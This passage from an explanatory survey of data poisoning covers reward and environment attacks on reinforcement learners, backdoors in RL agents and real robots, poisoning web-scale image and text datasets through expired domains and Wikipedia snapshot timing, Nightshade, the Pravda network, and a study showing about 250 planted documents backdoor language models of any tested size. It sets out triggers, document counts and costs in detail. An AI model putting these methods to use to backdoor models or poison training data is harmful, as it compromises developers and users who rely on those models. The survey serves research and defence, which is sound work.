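The learning program in the last row is itself a reinforcement learner. Its environment is the victim's learning process, and its actions are the changes to the victim's rewards. On its own, it never taught the victim all the target actions in the larger tests, but when it started from the hand-designed attack, it usually improved on it. In one task on a grid of 100 cells, it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

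The adaptive attacker's speed comes from large reward changes as well as better information. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. When changes were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones. The proof that adaptive attacks are fast covers only policies with few target states, because each target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate. With two actions and a rate of 0.1, that factor is 20.

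All these results come from small simulated worlds. The proofs of the limits assume that the agent gives less and less weight to new rewards as it learns, but the simulated agents gave each new reward a weight of 0.9 throughout. Also, few outsiders could read an agent's Q values at every step.

### An attacker who begins with no knowledge

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the environment or the learning algorithm. Their example is a seller on a shopping site who fakes purchases and reviews to promote a product, without knowing how the market or the ranking system works. The attacker targets a series of agents learning the same task, and sees their situations, actions and true rewards. The attack, U2, has two phases.

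In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. No action is now better than any other, but an efficient learner has to try them all to detect this. While it does so, the attacker records where each action leads and the reward it would have earned without the attack. After each agent, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the records, and stops exploring once those environments are similar enough to one another.

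The attacker then lowers the rewards of actions outside the target policy and leaves the target's own actions alone. If the environment were known exactly, the smallest sufficient reduction for action $a$ in state $s$ would be

$$\Delta^{*}(s,a)=\Big[Q^{\dagger}(s,a)-V^{\dagger}(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\Big]^{+}$$

$Q^{\dagger}(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ once and following the target policy afterwards, and $V^{\dagger}(s)$ is the value of following the target policy from the start. The last term is a safety margin, which is larger for states that the agent rarely visits. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The attacker has only estimates, and so uses the highest plausible $Q^{\dagger}$ and the lowest plausible $V^{\dagger}$ and $\mu$.

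In the two-state example, an agent that always moves earns nothing, so $V^{\dagger}$ is 0 and staying once is worth 1. The attacker lowers the reward for staying by slightly more than 1. The smallest edit to the stored log also raised the reward for moving, but on a live agent the attacker would have to make that increase at every step. If the attacker leaves the rewards for moving alone, it rarely has to change a reward once the agent has learned to move.

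The attack's average cost per step, which includes a penalty whenever an agent departs from the target policy, falls towards zero as the number of agents and the number of steps per agent increase. Rakhsha and colleagues note that a learner's efficiency helps the attacker. An efficient learner makes few mistakes as measured by the altered rewards it receives, so it soon stops departing from the target policy.

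The main text supports these claims with proofs and contains no experiments. The amount of exploration can also be very large. For example, the stopping rule requires about 15 million observations of each action in each state in the two-state world with 1,000 agents, if reward noise is about 1, the failure parameter is 0.05 and the attacker accepts reductions up to 1 larger than necessary.

This attacker knows little but has a great deal of access. A seller who posts fake reviews can't replace every reward the ranking system receives, or see what the true rewards would have been. The operator would probably also notice that the first agents, trained on coin tosses, had learned nothing useful. The result shows that keeping an algorithm secret gives little protection against someone who controls the whole reward signal, but most outsiders control only part of it.

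### Changing what happens instead of what it earns

An attacker may find it easier to change the environment than the rewards. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that manages a shop's stock. What happens after each order depends on supply and demand, which others in the market can influence. If a rival buys up the goods whenever stocks are low, the agent may learn to order too much. An engineer who recalculates the recorded rewards will find no discrepancy, because the shop really did lose sales.

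To make an action less attractive, the attacker makes it lead less often to good states and more often to the worst one. Shifting a probability $p$ from a state worth $V_k$ to one worth $V_{\min}$ lowers the action's value by $\gamma p(V_k-V_{\min})$. It changes two probabilities by $p$ each, so the cost is $2p\,C_p$, where $C_p$ is the price of a unit change in probability. With $C_r$ as the price of a unit change in reward, changing the environment is cheaper if

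$$\gamma\,C_r\,(V_k-V_{\min})>2\,C_p$$

If both prices are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, this holds when the two states differ in value by more than about 2.2. The difference may well be that large if an agent can get stuck in a bad state for a long time.

But changing the environment alone doesn't always work. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses "stay" earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whichever state it ends up in, so the attacker can't teach it to move without altering a reward. An attacker who can change both the rewards and the environment has more options, but working out the attack is harder because the problem is no longer convex in general. It becomes convex again if the attacker changes nothing about the target policy's own actions, as in U2.

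Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the original environment, and they support their proofs only with simulations. The values of $C_r$ and $C_p$ are also inputs to the calculation rather than measurements, so the theory doesn't tell us how much money an attacker would need to buy up a shop's stock, for example.

### A trigger in a deep agent

An agent with a backdoor misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, unlike the agents in the attacks so far, which openly follow the policy they were taught. In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea planted backdoors in agents that use neural networks. They assume the attacker has broken into the machine on which the agent trains. The attacker lets the agent finish an episode, one complete run of the task, then adds the trigger to a small share of the recorded observations and rewrites the rewards. Waiting until the episode ends gives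 the attacker some of the hindsight that an attacker on a live agent usually lacks.

Earlier backdoor attacks paid a fixed bonus $c$ for the target action when the trigger was present, and charged the same amount for any other action. That can fail if the target action has bad consequences later. Suppose $c$ is 1, the target action leads to a crash after which the agent earns nothing, and braking leads to a future worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, braking is worth $-1+9=8$ and the target action only 1, so the agent brakes. The SleeperNets attacker also subtracts the estimated value of the future:

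$$r'_t=\pm c-\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$$

Braking is now worth $-1-9+9=-1$, and the target action is still worth 1. The attacker also corrects the previous step's reward so the agent doesn't learn to seek or avoid situations with the trigger.

The tests used six simulated tasks, including motorway driving, Bitcoin trading and two Atari games. With the trigger present, the agents chose the target action 100 per cent of the time in all six. Without it, they earned at least 96.5 per cent as much as unpoisoned agents. In the motorway task, altering 0.25 per cent of the observations was enough for a success rate above 95 per cent. Two older attacks did worse, but Rathbun and colleagues had restricted both to make the comparison fair, for example by not letting the attacker override the agent's actions. The false rewards can become very large, so a developer who scans for outliers might find them.

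### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Robots often learn in simulators written by someone else. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed how a simulator's developer could plant a trigger by changing the environment. Their attack, called Daze, doesn't require seeing or changing any rewards, which the victim often computes separately.

The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent carry on from the same situation. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead. Random actions usually earn low rewards, so the agent learns to obey the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the task, because acting randomly is a poor strategy in almost any task.

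On three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1 per cent of steps, the agents took an action close to the target 92 to 99 per cent of the time. On four Atari games, the rate was 98 per cent or higher with the trigger in 0.3 per cent of steps. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents generally did about as well as clean ones. In the robot tasks, the trigger was an artificial signal added to the agent's input, which a real attacker might not be able to send to a finished robot.

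Two further tasks used triggers visible to a depth camera, and the researchers transferred the trained agents to physical robots. When the trigger was present, one robot, which normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, accelerated and crashed. The other, which was supposed to carry a ball to a table, turned sharply and dropped it. Rathbun and colleagues believe this is the first time such a backdoor has worked on real robots. It is good evidence that a trigger can still work outside the simulator, but the reported success rates of 92 and 93 per cent come from simulation.

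Many defences need clean data to compare with a suspect agent's inputs, and a developer with a malicious simulator doesn't have any. Rathbun and colleagues recommend in-house or open-source simulators, whose code the developer can inspect. A developer could also check whether the simulated robot moved as the agent commanded. This would reveal the random actions, unless they looked like the random disturbances that many simulators add to prepare robots for the real world.

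## Datasets collected from the public web

Developers of large language models and image generators take training data from millions of websites, and anyone can set up a website. To poison such a model, an outsider has to get text or an image into the dataset and hope it stays there until training begins.

### How web pages become training data

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Site owners can help crawlers by publishing a sitemap, a list of their pages. They can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to skip certain pages, but crawlers can ignore it. The best-known public archive of crawled pages, Common Crawl, releases about 2 billion pages a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Many developers use these crawls for pretraining, the first and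 largest stage of training a language model.

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead offers snapshots, which are copies of the whole site at one time. It makes snapshots of the English edition twice a month. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a larger text collection.

Image collections are often too big to share, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries.

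Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could. They found one weakness in datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and another in datasets built from snapshots of web content.

### Images that change after someone lists them

The maintainer of a list looks at an image once, but users may download it from the listed address years later. In the meantime, whoever controls the address can put a different image there. Control can change hands if the owner stops paying the registration fee for the domain name, which then goes back on sale while the list still contains the old address and caption.

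Carlini and colleagues counted the images on expired domains in ten datasets, and later added three datasets released after the first version of their paper. The table shows seven of the thirteen.

| Dataset | Images or entries | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
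| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 million | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

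For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which in LAION-400M is about 41,000 images. (For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) Older lists are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, since collecting it had taken almost a year.

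This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker takes over a domain. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. They recorded more than 800 such downloads.

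The attacker can replace an image but not its caption, so this is a clean-label attack. To test whether it works, Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image classifier on it. For each of ten categories, such as "apple", they picked 1,000 captions containing the word, all from domains an attacker could have bought, and replaced their images with copies of one unrelated picture. The replaced images made up 0.00025 per cent of the dataset per category, and the domains for all ten would have cost at most $1,000. The classifier then gave the picture the wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. In a similar test, a filter for sexual and other unsafe images wrongly blocked 90 per cent of the harmless pictures the researchers had chosen.

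The test used exact copies, however. A developer who removes duplicate images before training would probably have discarded nearly all of them.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this weakness. In CC-3M they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough because they examined only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

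### Edits that a snapshot captures

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. A snapshot can preserve a false edit after its removal from the live site. Suppose someone makes the edit at time $e$, the snapshot copies the article at time $t$, and an editor undoes the change after a delay $\Delta$. The snapshot contains the false version if

$$e\le t<e+\Delta$$

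With two snapshots a month, an edit made at a random time and left up for an hour has about a 1 in 365 chance of being in one. The chance is much higher if the attacker can predict when an article will be copied, and this was possible because Wikipedia's snapshots copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an outsider could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, on average. In their data, about 32 per cent of the edits that were reversed stayed up for longer than that.

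They combined these figures to estimate that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would get into a snapshot. The estimate is lower than 32 per cent because it counts an edit as successful only if it comes before the earliest possible copying time and survives until the latest possible one. The researchers made no edits themselves, and inferred the delays from the comments editors leave when they undo a change.

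This figure is better understood as an attacker's chance of success per article, although the paper describes it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. To poison 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to vandalise every article within about a day. Carlini and colleagues accept that edit limits and IP address bans would prevent this. An attacker interested in only a few articles would run into those limits less quickly, and could try again if the first edit failed.

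Wikipedia editions in other languages can be more exposed. Of the 35 that the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

### Hashes and delays

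A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a list of addresses includes a hash for each image, the downloading program can discard every image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets now publish these hashes, including CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues added hash checking as an option in the most popular downloading program.

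The check also removes many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match it. Losing so many harmless images may explain why the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but almost none of the programs people used to download these datasets checked them.

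The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing and therefore exposes no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that the protection was missing nearly everywhere, including from the three datasets published after their warning. The reviewers are right that the remedy was already known, but the reply matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust a download.

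Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order. If it spread the copying over 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, the random order would protect about 90 per cent of articles against a single false edit. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors catch 50 per cent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

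Neither remedy suits Common Crawl. It has no original version known to be clean and no editors who review changes, and a page can legitimately change completely from one month to the next.

### What happens between the crawl and the training run

Before training, developers remove duplicates and discard pages that score badly for quality. Removing duplicates works against attackers who repeat one message many times, but not against those who write many different texts. For images, developers often use a program that compares each picture with its caption and discards pairs that don't match.

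Developers rarely reveal which pages they keep, so DFRLab tested a finished model, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B Base. DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The base version has had no training as a chatbot, which makes memorised text easier to extract.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced nothing from them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. The test can therefore confirm that a text was in the training data, but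 can't show that it was absent.

Some propaganda stays out of web datasets because the crawler doesn't load it. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, built websites that load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without the article text. Press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, and Llama could reproduce one nearly word for word.

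### Artists who alter their own pictures

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) presents a poisoning tool for artists and companies whose pictures developers collect without permission. The tool is meant to make unlicensed collection risky, because developers can ignore robots.txt files and opt-out lists. Treated pictures look almost unchanged to people, but an image generator trained on them learns something false, such as that the word "dog" means a cat.

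An image generator is trained on hundreds of millions of images, but only a small fraction of them show any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92 per cent of the nouns checked each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of the captions. An attacker who targets one subject therefore has to counteract only the clean images of that subject, not the whole collection.

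The simplest attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It took 500 to 1,000 images, and an ordinary caption check found 89 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean images. Nightshade instead applies feature collision to a real picture of a dog, $x$, with its true caption. It looks for the small change $\delta$ that brings the picture closest to one of a cat, $x_a$, in the network's internal representation $F$:

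$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le p$$

The limit $p$ keeps the change hard to see. The cat pictures come from an image generator, which makes them very typical of cats, so all the poisoned images push the model in the same direction.

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on one model trained from scratch and on three existing models that they trained further. With about 50 poisoned images, 70 to 80 per cent of the pictures a model produced for the targeted word were wrong, and with 200 the figure was over 84 per cent. The damage spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "husky" when the target was "dog". The attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time after a model was trained on 500 poisoned images and then on 200,000 more clean ones.

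The small number of poisoned images needed depends on the size of the training run. The researchers trained each existing model on only 100,000 new clean images. If 0.1 per cent of these showed dogs, the share the paper gives, 100 poisoned images would match them in number. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images had to equal about 2 per cent of the clean images related to the subject, and it rose in proportion as the researchers added clean images. At that rate, poisoning "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic would take about 12,500 images.

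The researchers also damaged Stable Diffusion XL as a whole by poisoning 250 subjects with 100 images each. By standard measures, its pictures were then worse than those of a generator from 2017. The attack took 25,000 poisoned images, which would be a fifth of the total if the update again had 100,000 clean ones. Many artists acting together could produce that many, but a developer would also have to collect them all for one update.

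Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. The download count is evidence of interest, but it doesn't measure how many treated pictures ended up in a training set. All the evidence of damage comes from models that the researchers poisoned themselves.

Several of the defences tested in the Nightshade paper had little effect. The caption check found only 47 per cent of Nightshade images, and replacing all captions with automatically written ones lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points. The paper also argues that even a perfect detector would serve artists, since a developer who discards all treated pictures is no longer training on them.

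Later work weakens that argument. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the protection tools to treat pictures and trained a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. LightShed can also remove the treatment, so a developer could still train on the picture. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers published the method to tell artists that the tools have major problems. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can strip many kinds of protective change when given a simple written instruction. Even if artists update their tools, they can't re-treat the copies a developer has already downloaded.

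### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, want to harm AI itself rather than protect their own work. They write on their website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. As Landymore (2026) describes the plan in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, website owners hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links collect computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told the technology news site The Register that members of the project work for major American AI companies.

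According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, The Register also reported that the project was inspired by research from the AI company Anthropic on how few malicious documents an attacker needs. But an availability attack on a model's programming ability has a different goal from planting one behaviour, and may need far more data. Developers also already deal with a lot of buggy code written by honest programmers.

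Landymore leaves open how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can filter out the code. No published evidence shows that any of it has entered a training set or made a model worse. The project promises a practically endless supply of the code, so removing duplicates might not help much. But developers can also follow the public links and could use the samples to train a filter, as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade.

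Other activists, in a Reddit group called r/poison with 46,000 followers, once got an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A search summary can draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

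### The Pravda network

The same confusion affects the best-known political case, Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

Its operators have not announced that they want to influence AI, unlike the makers of Nightshade and Poison Fountain. Researchers infer that aim from its huge output and small readership. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic, writes only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab calls the intention almost certain.

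Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned contractor, provide more direct evidence about a different Russian operation. They describe a plan for some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian report that cites Bloomberg. The documents make the theory about Pravda more plausible, but they don't describe Pravda's plans.

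Pravda's articles have reached Common Crawl, a source of training data. DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the English-language site there by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The site's sitemap makes its pages easy for crawlers to find. But even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up only 0.002 per cent of it. Much of the material is copied, so removing duplicates might eliminate a large part of it. Pravda could still account for a large share of the pages about a claim that few other sites discuss, for the same reason that Nightshade needs few pictures of a rare subject.

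Nobody has demonstrated that these pages changed a model. DFRLab predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but it couldn't test for such an effect with Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles appeared.

The evidence most people cite is a March 2025 report from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories and found that they repeated Pravda's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to training, but a NewsGuard quotation in Meduza (2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they look up before answering.

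A false web page can affect a chatbot's answers without any training on it. In Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist describes publishing an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, it is much more likely that the chatbots found the page through live search than that they were retrained within a day. An operator can stop such answers by blocking the site from search results.

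In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites are a sign of grooming. Their small audit found little evidence of it, and they attribute the references to gaps in the available information. If a rumour is so obscure that no reliable outlet has covered it, a search may return only the sites that spread it. NewsGuard asked about false stories that Pravda had published, so its questions were more likely than ordinary ones to involve such gaps.

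Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR also got a low figure. Chatbots named Pravda as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, although Pravda's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. A larger study by the think tank Demos found more cause for concern about a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the foundation's claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos, too, emphasised false material that chatbots find through web search.

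A propagandist can look for topics with little reliable coverage and publish on them, so the critics' explanation is compatible with deliberate manipulation. DFRLab itself thinks the claims about biological laboratories may have an outsized effect because so few non-Russian sources discuss them. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this happens and whether it affects training. To tell whether the articles influence a model through training or through web search, researchers could question models with web search switched off, and compare versions trained before and after the articles appeared.

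A developer can exclude Pravda's known domains from both training data and search results, but this wouldn't remove its claims from other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network as a source, and a filter on Pravda's domains wouldn't exclude those articles.

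## A language model pretrained on a few hundred planted documents

A few planted pages among billions may have no effect on a model, so an attacker who can get text into a training set still has to know how much is enough. Earlier experiments on pretraining gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow, because 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

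*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to plant one simple kind of backdoor, however large the dataset is. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### The planted documents

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token, so each document pushed the model toward producing gibberish after the trigger. The attacker wanted the model to write normally when the trigger was absent.

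Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, because researchers can test it only after training the model to refuse such requests.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" because it makes good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in each dataset, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

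To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $m$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i\Big)$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it has a probability of 1 in 20. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text becomes noticeably worse.

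### The same number at every size

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The experiments included no number in between, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this is, and how many such documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1 per cent.

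| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.000004 per cent of its training data, though this extrapolates beyond the experiments. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab questioned about Russian propaganda, has 31 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

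### Order, density and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a second behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published versions saved during training, so the researchers could resume from one of these instead of starting from scratch.

The training program processes examples in groups called batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch. The researchers varied how many batches contained poison and how much of each batch was poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more of them when they were packed into a few batches, possibly because all the examples in a batch contribute to a single update. This would rarely matter to a real attacker, whose documents would nearly always end up in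 different batches.

To test the effect of data order, researchers took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned to switch languages after about four such batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Four batches hold about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is distributed, but it hardly grows with the amount of clean data.

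Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones this took. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. It worked more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total, they fitted the formula

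$$\text{success rate}\approx\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones for the same success rate. But the fit is rough, and for 80 per cent success among 1,000 examples, the formula gives 32 poisoned ones, fewer than the reported range. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

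Some training settings affected the attack more than the amount of clean data did. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered more in fine-tuning than it had for Pythia. In the Llama tests, placing all the poisoned examples first mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed undid their effect.

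### Why a rare trigger may need a fixed number

How easily an attacker could change a word's score in SpamBayes depended more on how many honest messages contained the word than on the size of the whole mail collection.

Imagine a language model that predicts what follows a phrase purely by counting. If $k$ planted documents continue the phrase with gibberish and $c$ clean documents continue it normally, the model predicts gibberish with probability

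$$\frac{k}{k+c}$$

Nobody else writes the trigger, so $c$ is zero and the probability of gibberish is 1, whatever the size of the dataset. If the trigger instead occurred in one of every million clean documents, a dataset of 100 million documents would contain 100 clean documents with the trigger as well as the 250 planted ones, and the probability would be 71 per cent. A dataset of 2 billion documents would contain 2,000 such clean documents, and the probability would fall to 11 per cent.

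A neural network uses the same parameters for all text, so training on clean text could erase what the model has learned from one planted document before it reaches the next. On average, about a billion tokens separated planted documents in the run with 13 billion parameters, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's run, yet the attack worked in both. Either clean text hardly disturbs the response to a phrase it never contains, or larger models make up for the longer gaps by learning more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that the second effect may contribute. Their runs with half and twice the usual amount of text help separate the explanations because the model's size stays the same, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

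The counting argument also fits the Nightshade experiments with image generators. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of the same subject. So what matters may be the ratio of poisoned to clean examples about the same thing. Souly and colleagues did not test this directly. A test would need triggers that differ in how often they occur in clean text.

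### General damage depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to counteract the effect of all the clean data, so the damage depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, as in Kearns and Li's bound.

In the room temperature example, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings are false and give 50 degrees, while the accurate ones give 20. The mean moves by $30\varepsilon$, so the squared error on accurate readings rises by $900\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the share of false readings therefore quadruples the added error, from 0.09 at 1 per cent to 0.36 at 2 per cent.

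Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that when poisoned data is a small share of the training data, the damage generally grows with the square of that share, if the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined optimum. The loss is flat at that optimum, so a small shift in the parameters does very little harm.

Real language models behaved differently. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and inserted either gibberish or text that switches to French. They then measured perplexity on clean text, relative to a model trained without poison. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

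$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

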